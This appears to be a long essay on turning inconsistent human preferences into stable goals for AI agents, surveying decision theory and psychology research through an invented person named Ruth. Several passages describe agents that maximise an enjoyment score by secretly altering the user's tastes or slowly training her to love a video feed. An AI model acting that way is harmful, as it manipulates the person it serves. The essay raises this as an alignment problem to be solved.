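# Specifying stable human goals for AI agents from inconsistent human preferences

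## Goals, preferences and the objective of an AI agent

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. An AI agent is a system that chooses its own steps toward a result, so part of the work is specifying that result in a form a machine can act on. Researchers usually start from people's preferences, but these are a poor basis for a specification because they contradict one another, vary with the wording of a question, and change over the years, sometimes under the influence of the systems that serve them. A person with inconsistent preferences may still have lasting goals, though, and an agent could perhaps pursue those instead.

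Ruth, an invented person, wants to keep enjoying her evenings. Most nights she opens a video feed on her phone and scrolls for two hours without enjoying it. She would refuse a pill that made her enjoy the feed. Many people would recognise themselves in her, but describing her without contradiction requires distinguishing between several words that everyday speech uses interchangeably.

Ruth's choice is what she does, which in this case is to open the feed. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another at a given time. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*. On that view, Ruth prefers the feed because she picks it. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that helps to explain choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia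 of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). On this second view, Ruth can prefer a film to the feed and still open the feed. We can say that she chose badly by her own standards only if "preference" means a judgement.

A goal is a state or course of affairs that a person is disposed to bring about or keep, and that organises many separate choices. Ruth's goal of enjoyable evenings affects which tickets she buys, whom she phones and whether she deletes the app. She can give in to the feed on Tuesday and still have the goal on Wednesday. Molinaro and Collins (2023) use the word more broadly in their cognitive science review, *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, for any representation of a future state that an agent is motivated to realise. This includes brief goals, such as a skier's aim of finding her friends on the slope. Ruth's conflict is between the long term and the short term, and the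 alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong models an inconsistent person as having one long-term and one short-term reward at every turn.

Tastes are what a person enjoys at a given time, and enjoyment is the pleasant quality of the experience itself. A person's choices don't necessarily reveal either. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish "decision utility", the weight an outcome has in a decision, from "experienced utility", how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters and regularly uses the one that hurts. An observer who saw only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him. They also argue that people with normal memories make choices that don't maximise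 their experienced utility.

A person's tastes are the rule that determines how much she enjoys something in a given situation. Kahneman and colleagues note that salt tastes better when the body is short of sodium, and that food stops being pleasant after enough of it. If hunger and sodium levels count as part of the situation, enjoyment changes in these cases while tastes stay the same. Learning to like coffee, chilli or opera changes the tastes themselves. The line between the two kinds of change depends partly on how much the description of the situation includes, which will matter to anyone who wants to forbid a machine from changing people's tastes. Goals make the line harder to draw. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that marathon runners' satisfaction depends on the finishing time they had set themselves, so a person who adopts a new goal may slightly change what she enjoys.

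### Numbers for what a person wants

A utility function assigns one option a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers it. The name is misleading because nineteenth-century economists used "utility" to mean pleasure. In the modern usage, the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them. A high number for the film means that Ruth ranks it high, regardless of how she would feel while watching it.

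A reward function, the usual tool in machine learning, assigns a number to each action in each situation, higher for better, and the agent tries to collect the largest total over time. A utility function can rank whole courses of events, while a reward function scores them step by step, so some preferences are lost when converting one to the other. Suppose Ruth wants at most two feed evenings a week. A rule based only on tonight would score the third such evening the same as the first, unless the description of tonight includes a running count. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list this inability to express preferences that extend over time among the limits of ordinary reward functions.

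An AI agent's objective is what developers build or train it to bring about. The objective belongs to the agent and may not match any of Ruth's goals or preferences. An agent whose objective is to give her whatever she chooses will show her the feed. One that acts on her preference for tonight will put on a film. One that maximises her enjoyment, with no further condition, has a reason to secretly give her the pill.

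For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences are complete and transitive. *Completeness* requires that for any two options, the person either ranks one above the other or counts them as equal. This is easy with two films, but a person may have no ranking of, say, the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. *Transitivity* requires that if the concert is at least as good as the film, and the film is at least as good as the feed, then the concert is at least as good as the feed.

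A cycle breaks transitivity. Suppose Ruth prefers phoning a friend to watching a film, because she likes company. She prefers the film to the feed, because someone took trouble over it. And she prefers the feed to the phone call, because the call takes effort. Each ranking has a sensible reason behind it. Now try to write down numbers:

u(call) > u(film), u(film) > u(feed), u(feed) > u(call)

Together, these imply that u(call) is greater than u(call), which no number can satisfy. More precise measurement will not help, because the ordering itself is inconsistent.

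The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that they cost money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She takes A to a shop and trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of her earlier trades, and a real collector might well catch on after one round. But the example shows the problem an agent working for her would face, since she would pay to replace any stamp it could get her.

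Describing the options more finely can remove any cycle. The philosopher John Broome holds that if the available alternatives change how a person sees an option, the description of the option should include them. "The feed, when the alternative was a call" and "the feed, when the alternative was a film" then become different options with different utilities, which removes the cycle. This is legitimate, but it soon becomes uninformative, because with fine enough descriptions some utility function fits everything anyone does. One such function gives 1 to exactly what the person did and 0 to everything else. It would fit Ruth's evenings perfectly but give no guidance about next week. So a utility function that fits her behaviour is not by itself evidence of a goal. A goal has to connect many choices under descriptions that Ruth would recognise.

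Rankings also leave out how much better one option is than another. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to measure this. Suppose the concert counts as 1, the feed as 0, and the film somewhere between, and Ruth is offered a gamble that yields the concert with some probability and otherwise the feed. If she is indifferent between the film and the gamble when the chance of the concert is three quarters, the film gets 3/4. The scale is arbitrary, so if the feed counted as 1 and the concert as 5, the film would get 4.

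For this to work in general, preferences over gambles must meet two more conditions. *Continuity* guarantees that a probability like Ruth's three quarters exists. *Independence* means that the ranking of two gambles should not depend on what they have in common. If Ruth prefers the concert to the film, she should also prefer "heads the concert, tails an early night" to "heads the film, tails an early night", because the early night is the same in both. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s that many people's choices between money gambles break independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if she can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function, that is, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

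### Three senses of "stable"

All four conditions concern a person's preferences at one moment. Ruth could satisfy them all today, and again tomorrow with her preferences in reverse order. Calling a preference or goal stable is therefore a further claim, and writers mean at least three things by "stable".

A preference may be stable *across descriptions*. A plan that puts Ruth in front of the feed on ten evenings out of thirty is the same plan as one that keeps twenty evenings free of it, so a preference that is stable in this sense ranks them equally. Decision theorists call this frame invariance. A separate reference entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, lists it first among the principles that the main versions of expected utility theory share, but notes that people often violate it.

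A preference may be stable *over time*, so that Ruth still has it next year. Stability across descriptions doesn't guarantee this, because a preference that doesn't depend on wording can still disappear within months.

A preference may also be stable *on reflection*, meaning that Ruth would keep it after thinking it through. People judge this by consulting their meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have. Ruth's preference for the feed may last for years and stay the same however the question is worded, but she would still be glad to lose it.

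Reflection can settle a conflict between two preferences without showing which is the real one. The blog post *Humans are not agents* describes a man who does not want to live past a hundred, but who every year wants to live until the next, and predictably always will. Both preferences last over time, but they cannot both be satisfied. Whoever manages his schedule must send him to one of two philosophers. One would persuade him to follow his long-term preferences and the other his short-term ones, and whichever he meets first will convince him permanently. His view will then be stable over time and on reflection, but the person managing his schedule will have chosen it. The post adds that an AI that helps people while learning their preferences will have many similar opportunities to determine what they end up preferring. Endorsement on reflection therefore counts for less when the agent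 that wants the endorsement also arranges the reflection.

### The enjoyment goal

Ruth's refusal of the pill suggests that she wants more than pleasant evenings. She may have the enjoyment goal, which is to keep having experiences one enjoys without any change in what one enjoys. This goal is simple to state, but whether people really have it is an empirical question.

On its own, the continuation clause, which requires that enjoyable experiences keep coming, permits the pill. The pill might even be the best option if only pleasure and pain count. Kahneman and colleagues, however, apply their measure only where a separate value judgement has already made experienced utility the relevant standard, and they do not treat pleasure and pain as governing all human action. The non-alteration clause requires only that Ruth's tastes stay as they are, so by itself it would be satisfied if she spent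 the rest of her life on the feed, disliking it exactly as much as she does now.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses notation that helps distinguish the clauses. It replaces the standard model's single reward function with a family of functions, written R with a subscript θ, where θ picks out one member. For Ruth, θ stands for her current tastes. Suppose an evening on the feed scores 2 under her present θ and 9 under the θ that the pill would produce. The evening is the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because θ has changed. The continuation clause concerns the scores, while the non-alteration clause concerns θ.

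"Unaltered" can still be read in two ways. Read literally, it would rule out Ruth ever coming to like opera, which is surely not what she meant when she turned down the pill. A narrower reading rules out only changes in her tastes that would not have happened without the AI agent. This is closer to what she meant, but it requires a comparison with the life she would have led without the agent, which nobody observes. It also rules out any change in her tastes that the agent causes, even one she would have welcomed.

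This looseness does little harm with a human helper. If Ruth asks a friend to help her have better evenings, the friend knows without being told not to drug her. An agent that maximises an objective looks for the highest-scoring action available to it, and a more powerful agent has more actions available. Suppose the objective is the number Ruth gives when her phone asks how much she is enjoying herself, and an ordinary evening gets a 4. An agent that can only suggest films and remind her of concerts might raise that to 7. One that also controls what she sees in her feed for months might raise it to 9 by slowly training her to love the feed. Both agents have the same objective, but its flaw becomes apparent only with the more powerful one.

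Adding a badly worded second clause to the objective creates a different problem. A capable agent told to keep Ruth's tastes exactly as they are has a reason to steer her away from new friends and evening classes, since either might change what she likes. The pressure toward influence also arises outside invented cases involving pills. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence once people's reward functions can change.

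Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are too changeable and context-dependent to be the target for an assistant with a broad remit. They think such an assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. They may be right about the target. But a good assistant presumably does not rewrite the tastes of the person it works for, and deciding what that rules out raises the problem of Ruth and the pill again.

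Researchers still need to find out whether people have the enjoyment goal at all, or whether refusing the pill is another preference that a different wording would reverse. If people do have the goal, someone must be able to infer it from evenings like Ruth's and write it down exactly, while leaving her tastes free to change in the ordinary way. The written version is useful only if developers can get a powerful agent to pursue it.

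## What inconsistent choices say about a person's goals

There is a short argument that neither Ruth nor anyone else has a lasting goal: people choose inconsistently, and a person with a lasting goal would choose consistently. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise is well supported, because psychologists and economists have documented inconsistent choices for decades.

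The second premise leaves out the process that turns a goal into action, which alignment researchers call the planner. This process includes habit, haste, forgetting and bad arithmetic, so a driver can take a wrong turn while still wanting to get home. Even a planner that works well produces varied behaviour, since many actions can serve one goal. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological research in which people keep a goal but change how they pursue it when circumstances change. If Ruth picks a phone call over a concert on Monday and the concert over the call on Thursday, her ranking of the two has flipped, but her goal may well be the same.

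How much an inconsistency counts against a goal therefore depends on its cause, and noise counts least. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same small gambles up to fourteen times over several weeks. One gamble had a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents and a two-in-three chance of winning a prize, which varied from 5 to 16 cents. One participant never accepted when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. For prizes in between, the same person sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize grew. We would expect these contradictory answers from someone who steadily likes money but finds close calls hard, and they also show which calls are close.

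Other contradictions appear only because the record of a person's choices leaves out relevant information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written wishes for AI systems and found that many distinguish what a system should do by default from what it should do on request. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, which don't record this distinction, so a person who wants one thing by default and another on request would seem to contradict herself.

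Framing is a more serious problem. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the odds are identical. Their preference between treatments changes with the description, so an agent that took either answer as an instruction would be acting on the wording. But the patients' goal of staying alive doesn't change, and it is presumably why the wording affects them at all.

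### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In the best-studied contradiction, people rank the same two things in opposite orders depending on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The researchers asked 173 male students which bet in each pair they would rather play and, about an hour later, the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

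Someone who ranks bets by what they are worth to him should put the higher price on the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then priced the safe bet higher, and 144 of them never did.

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether carelessness could produce this inconsistency. They assumed that each student truly prefers one of the bets but makes random errors, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, the proportions of the four possible combinations of answers determine p(1 − p). This product is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. In their three experiments it came out at 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, so no value of p fits.

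One possible explanation is that people use different mental procedures to price bets and to choose between them. A person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A person choosing can compare the bets feature by feature and gives more weight to the odds.

For the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic recruited fourteen students, let them play for real money, took them through every bet three times and reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed these eleven and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how a dealer could exploit them, as one could exploit the stamp collector with cyclic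 preferences. The last two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. In a published interview transcript, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times but finally priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. A dealer could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he likes better, buy that back for 400 and keep 150 points a round.

Economists suspected that preference reversals were a laboratory artefact. Grether and Plott (1979) said they designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They tightened the controls and paid some participants according to their decisions. When participants chose the safe bet, they reversed 56 percent of the time if they were playing for imaginary money and 70 percent of the time if they were playing for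 real money. The two psychologists also found the effect outside the university, among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Loomes and Pogrebna found little sign that people's preferences are circular. They gave 184 people a safe bet with an 80 percent chance of £12 and a long shot with a 25 percent chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times, and also chose repeatedly between each bet and various sums of money, which let the researchers work out what each bet was worth to that person. By this measure, only 13 people valued one bet more but usually chose the other. When the same people stated directly what each bet was worth to them, 118 showed this kind of reversal, and 117 of those valued the long shot more but usually chose the safe bet. Of these, 85 valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could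 pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

Each method gave consistent results on its own. The values people stated for two different long shots had a correlation of 0.915, but for a single long shot, the correlation between the stated value and the value inferred from choices was only 0.165. Loomes and Pogrebna don't treat either method as the one that reveals true preferences. An agent that learned from only one method would get a consistent ranking and no evidence that the other method would contradict it.

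Still, everyone in these experiments presumably preferred more money to less, and the reversals don't cast doubt on that goal. They do undermine the idea that each person has one fixed rate for trading a better chance of winning against a bigger prize. This makes it harder to give a machine a person's goal, because a machine that bets on the person's behalf needs such a rate. Similarly, Ruth may want enjoyable evenings but have no settled view on how many dull ones she would risk for a wonderful one.

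### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Even consistent choices may not show that a person has a goal. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students saw six products and said whether they would buy each at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each. The digits are irrelevant to what a keyboard is worth, but students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, against $16 in the bottom fifth. The order was still steady, with more than 95 percent of the students valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

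A student might not know what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also tested an unpleasant noise that people could hear before pricing it. They asked 132 participants how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, while those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60. Everyone asked for sensibly larger payments for longer noises, but the gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

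A person's choices can satisfy the consistency conditions even if the person didn't have the preferences beforehand. An economist who saw only one person's answers would find an orderly schedule of prices and infer a settled dislike of noise with a definite money value. Ariely and colleagues think the person has instead remembered a partly arbitrary first answer and kept later ones consistent with it.

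People's dislike of the noise may be more stable than the price they put on it. In another experiment by the same researchers, with ninety students, the digits again shifted the payments people asked for. The students then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and the digits had no detectable effect on its rank. The sample was small enough that a small effect could have escaped notice. But if the result holds, the arbitrariness lies mostly in how people convert feelings into dollars.

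The same three researchers later found cases where people didn't know whether an experience would be pleasant or unpleasant. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if paid. The first group then offered money to attend, the second asked for money, and both named larger sums for longer readings. The first clause of the enjoyment goal doesn't clearly apply to such experiences, because the person doesn't yet know whether she enjoys them.

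Later work has lowered estimates of the anchoring effect on prices. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List also reported a more modest effect, according to the Nottingham School of Economics. But in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a 2013 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif argue that these data were entirely consistent with the original and that the replicators misread them as a failure. The broadest evidence is *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies by Maniadis and co-authors, which found a moderate overall effect, smaller than in the early reports. The $16 and $56 keyboards are therefore a poor guide to how far a typical price will move, but even a moderate effect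 shows that orderly answers can have an arbitrary starting point.

### Ten today or fifteen tomorrow

Ruth's trouble with her evenings looks more like present bias, which is giving extra weight to whatever is available now. Suppose she has a voucher for either a film today, worth 10 units of enjoyment to her, or a concert tomorrow, worth 15, and that when she decides, she halves the value of anything later than today.

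Today: film 10, concert ½ × 15 = 7.5

She takes the film. If she is offered the same pair a week ahead, with the film next Friday and the concert next Saturday, both count half because both are in the future.

A week ahead: film ½ × 10 = 5, concert ½ × 15 = 7.5

She plans to go to the concert. When Friday comes, the first calculation applies again and she wants to switch to the film, although neither the film nor the concert has changed.

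One lasting goal plus a bias can explain Ruth's choices. She wants as much enjoyment as she can get, and the concert always offers more, but her planner halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. On this explanation, choosing the film on Friday is a mistake, and an assistant that made the concert booking hard to cancel would be helping her.

Two competing selves explain her choices equally well. A patient self counts every day the same, an impatient self counts only today, and each gets half the weight. For the film today, each self contributes ½ × 10, for a total of 10. For the concert tomorrow, the patient self contributes ½ × 15 and the impatient self nothing, for a total of 7.5. A week ahead, only the patient self values either option, so the totals are 5 for the film and 7.5 for the concert. These totals match the earlier ones, as they would for any rewards on any dates, because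 the two selves together always give full weight to today and half weight to everything later. On this account, the assistant that locks in the concert is siding with the patient self rather than correcting a mistake. Armstrong's long-term and short-term rewards divide her in a similar way.

Ruth may also be making no mistake and have no inner conflict. Perhaps half of the things people promise her for later never happen. A promised 15 is then worth 7.5 to her, and she is right to take the film. An observer could test this explanation by making the promises more reliable. No such test can distinguish the bias explanation from the two-selves explanation, because both predict the same choices. This is an example of a general problem in inferring goals from behaviour.

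People's reports about their choices are another source of evidence. For *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) had 205 adults wear beepers for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires as they occurred. Participants described how strong each desire was, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they tried to resist it, and whether they acted on it. Most desires didn't conflict with a goal. Participants tended to resist those that did, with mixed success. In a companion paper from the same year, desires for media use and for work led to the most failures of self-control, so Ruth's difficulty with her feed is common.

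These reports are hard to reconcile with the view that people have no goals beyond the desire of the moment. Without some longer-lasting aim, a passing desire would have nothing to conflict with. But the researchers asked about conflict, and the question may have led some people to find it. Two selves would also report conflict, so the study can't show whether Ruth's conflict involves one self or more.

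### Misjudging enjoyment, and wanting without liking

A person may also consistently seek enjoyment but be wrong about what will bring it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which people held one hand in painfully cold water for sixty seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for sixty seconds, then kept it there for thirty more while the water warmed by one degree, which hurt less but was still painful. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, most chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one plus another thirty seconds of milder pain. This is probably because people remember how an episode ended better than how long it lasted. If their goal was to feel less pain, they still had that goal but chose the wrong trial because of how they remembered it.

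This kind of inconsistency casts the least doubt on whether a person has a goal, because it presupposes one. It is also where an assistant with good records could help most. For example, Ruth may reopen the feed because she remembers the one funny clip and has forgotten the other hundred minutes.

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has found a deeper split between wanting something and liking it, which depend on partly separate systems in the brain. He measures how much rats like a taste by their faces, since rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitterness. He and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, they showed the usual signs of pleasure. In other experiments, mice with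 unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly without showing more signs of liking it.

Berridge's "wanting" is an urge that cues such as smells and sounds can trigger. He distinguishes it from everyday wanting, in which a person has an outcome in mind and expects it to be good. When Ruth's phone buzzes, she reaches for it, even though she expects no pleasure and gets none. Applying the rat experiments to a video feed is speculative, and a facial expression is only indirect evidence of what an animal feels. But if something similar happens in Ruth, the hours she spends on the feed measure the urge and are weak evidence of how much she enjoys it.

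Addiction is also a problem for the idea that a goal is whatever organises many of a person's choices. Ruth's pull toward the feed organises few of hers, since she doesn't rearrange her week or borrow money for it. Someone with a severe addiction may do both, long after the drug has stopped being pleasant. On this view, obtaining the drug is one of that person's goals, and it may last for years. Whether an assistant should serve that goal depends on whether the person endorses it on reflection, which behaviour alone doesn't reveal.

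### Do people construct preferences or discover them?

Researchers disagree about whether people have a preference before anyone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who ran the betting experiments with Lichtenstein, came to believe that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question makes prominent. Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to eliminate the reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they act on them reliably. In his view, first answers are impulsive, and later ones come closer to what the person wanted all along.

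On both views, untrained people contradict themselves. If people discover their preferences, practice should reduce the contradictions, and people who started from different places should end up with the same answer. If people construct their preferences, different ways of asking should keep producing different answers, and any answers that do settle should depend on whatever cues people happened to get early on.

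Plott's view fits the evidence on bets in markets well. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets, and Collins and James (2015) credit them with reducing the incidence of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals were equally common in both directions, as random mistakes would be. Fudenberg and colleagues found no anchoring for lotteries in their experiments, which also supports Plott's view. They suggest that people's familiarity with risky choices about money may keep those choices relatively stable. The six students who corrected themselves after a little persuasion also behaved as if they had noticed a mistake.

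Slovic's view does better with experiences that have no familiar price. Ariely and colleagues auctioned their unpleasant noise in groups of six to eight people, where the three lowest bidders heard it and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids converged within each group, but not between groups that had started from different anchors. The average payment per noise was 8 cents in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. To someone watching a single group, people would have appeared to be discovering the true price. Ariely and colleagues add that participants in the auctions run by Grether and Cox had adjusted their own bids to the market price, so some of the improvement that supports Plott's view may come from people copying one another. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants stated prices in the middle of a long series of choices about the same bets, and the two methods still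 gave conflicting results.

Neither view fits every case, and each may be true of different ones. Kanwal and Tran, who favor the construction view, note that choosing changes a person's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Ruth has spent hundreds of evenings with friends, films and her phone, and she probably knows which she enjoys. She knows much less about what she would pay for a better evening, or whether she would like a poetry reading.

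Ruth's refusal of the pill is a harder case. If she constructs her answer on the spot, it should change when someone describes the pill as a treatment for boredom. If she has an underlying preference, Plott's method for bringing it out is repeated practice with feedback. That method fails here because, once she has taken the pill, she gives feedback as someone who loves the feed.

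## How long people's goals and values last

Ruth could refuse the pill today, no matter how it is described, and still ask for it in ten years. To find out whether people's goals last, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions years apart. Psychologists have done this for two things that resemble goals. Values are abstract ideals, such as security or helping others, that people apply across many situations. Life goals are narrower aims that shape years or decades, such as having children or a successful career.

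### Keeping one's rank and keeping one's level

When psychologists call values stable, they often mean that people keep their rank, so those who cared most about something at the start still care most about it later. They measure this with a correlation, which is close to 1 if people keep their rank and close to 0 if early answers don't help to predict later ones. Suppose four friends rate the importance of having fun at 5, 4, 3 and 2 when they are twenty, and at 4, 3, 2 and 1 when they are forty. The correlation is 1, although all four now care less about fun. If their ratings at forty were 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, the group's average would be the same as at twenty, but the friends' order would be reversed.

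An agent working for Ruth needs to know whether she still puts fun above security, so neither figure helps it much. It has to compare her values with one another. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, questioning 270 young adults three times at four-year intervals. For three quarters of them, the correlation between the earlier and later ordering of their values was above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The usual correlations, which compare people with one another, averaged 0.69 and 0.77.

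Shalom Schwartz devised the scheme that most of this research uses. It arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The values fall into four groups. *Openness to change* covers self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and its opposite, *conservation*, covers security, conformity and tradition. *Self-enhancement* covers achievement and power, and its opposite, *self-transcendence*, covers concern for other people and the wider world.

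A correlation below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that people's values changed. In earlier studies that Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) review in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the correlation averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years. Few people can have changed their ideals in six weeks, so noise in the questionnaires presumably lowers the correlations. The four-year correlations for young adults are higher than the one-to-two-year average, so the studies don't all follow the same pattern of decline over time.

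Values seem to become more stable with age, but they keep changing in adulthood. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues followed 465 high-school students from age 15 to 18 and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 between their earlier and later values. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied 242 German peace activists and sympathisers, whose average age rose from 28 to 46 during the study. Correlations between consecutive surveys, about three and a half years apart, ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The average importance of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. That rise is surprising for peace activists, but conservation also rose with age in a sample of 19,566 people representative of the German population.

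A little over 40 percent of the variation in the activists' answers came from individuals answering differently at different times. Smallenbroek and colleagues read this as evidence that values keep developing, but steady upward or downward trends in individuals accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent. The rest could be real ups and downs, but a good deal of it may be noise, because the questionnaire measured each of the ten values with a single item.

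Hedonism is the value closest to the enjoyment goal. Smallenbroek and colleagues report that a twelve-year Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues found no change in hedonism within individuals. This is encouraging for Ruth, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used the same Dutch panel, had only one item for hedonism, "a comfortable life". That is a limited measure because a person can go on wanting comfort while everything she enjoys changes. The values people care about most may also be the safest to rely on. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that more important values tended to be more stable.

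Life goals are closer to something an agent could act on. Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020) analyzed ratings by students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. The students rated the importance of some two dozen life goals at 18, repeatedly during college, and again at about 40, when 251 of them answered. The correlation between the first and last ratings, 22 years apart, was 0.63 for religious goals, 0.58 for family and relationships, and 0.36 for career and wealth. It was 0.41 for "hedonistic" goals, which were having fun, new experiences and an exciting lifestyle. The square of 0.41 is about 0.17, so the hedonistic ratings at 18 account for about a sixth of the differences between people at 40. The researchers had corrected for measurement error, so noise is unlikely to explain why people's ratings changed relative to one another.

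The average importance of the hedonistic goals fell by only about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread. As a group, people may want fun about as much at 40 as at 18, but this average is a poor guide to any one person.

These ratings have two other weaknesses as evidence about goals. First, a person doesn't have to give anything up to rate a goal as important, so she can give every goal the top rating without revealing which she would sacrifice for another. Second, as Atherton and colleagues point out, a goal may lose importance because the person has achieved it. Someone who has been happily married for ten years might rate "a satisfying marriage" lower than she did when she was single, and still do a great deal to keep the marriage. She still has the goal under the definition of a goal as something a person is disposed to bring about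 or keep.

### Predicting one's own change

An agent could ask Ruth whether she will still want the same things in ten years. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson give a reason to distrust her answer. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personality, values and favourite things had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted changes over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 28-year-olds with the memories of 38-year-olds. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered.

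People also overestimated how long their tastes would last when asked what they would pay for a concert. On average, they said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

The finding has drawn objections because most of the comparisons depend on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. The researchers checked memories of personality against a separate study that had tested its participants twice, about ten years apart, but old tastes in food or music are harder to check. Another objection is that the two groups grew up in different decades.

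Another objection is that people can predict the same rating in the future and still expect to change. Suppose Ruth rates her love of adventure at 4 and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5. If asked to predict her rating, she would sensibly say 4, so her predicted change is zero. But the average size of the change she should expect is two thirds of a point, because two of the three outcomes are a point away. A thousand people like Ruth would seem to underestimate how much they will change, even though none of them is under an illusion. The objection does not apply to questions that ask how much a person expects to change, regardless of direction.

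Even if the illusion is smaller than the original figures suggest, it affects the enjoyment goal directly. Someone who expects her tastes to stay the same sees no harm in telling an agent to preserve them. Ruth at 30 might happily sign an instruction that would keep her from half of what she would otherwise love at 45.

### Learning or noise?

People's answers can also change within days. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the life years a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of these came up twice in every session. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were up to three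 days apart.

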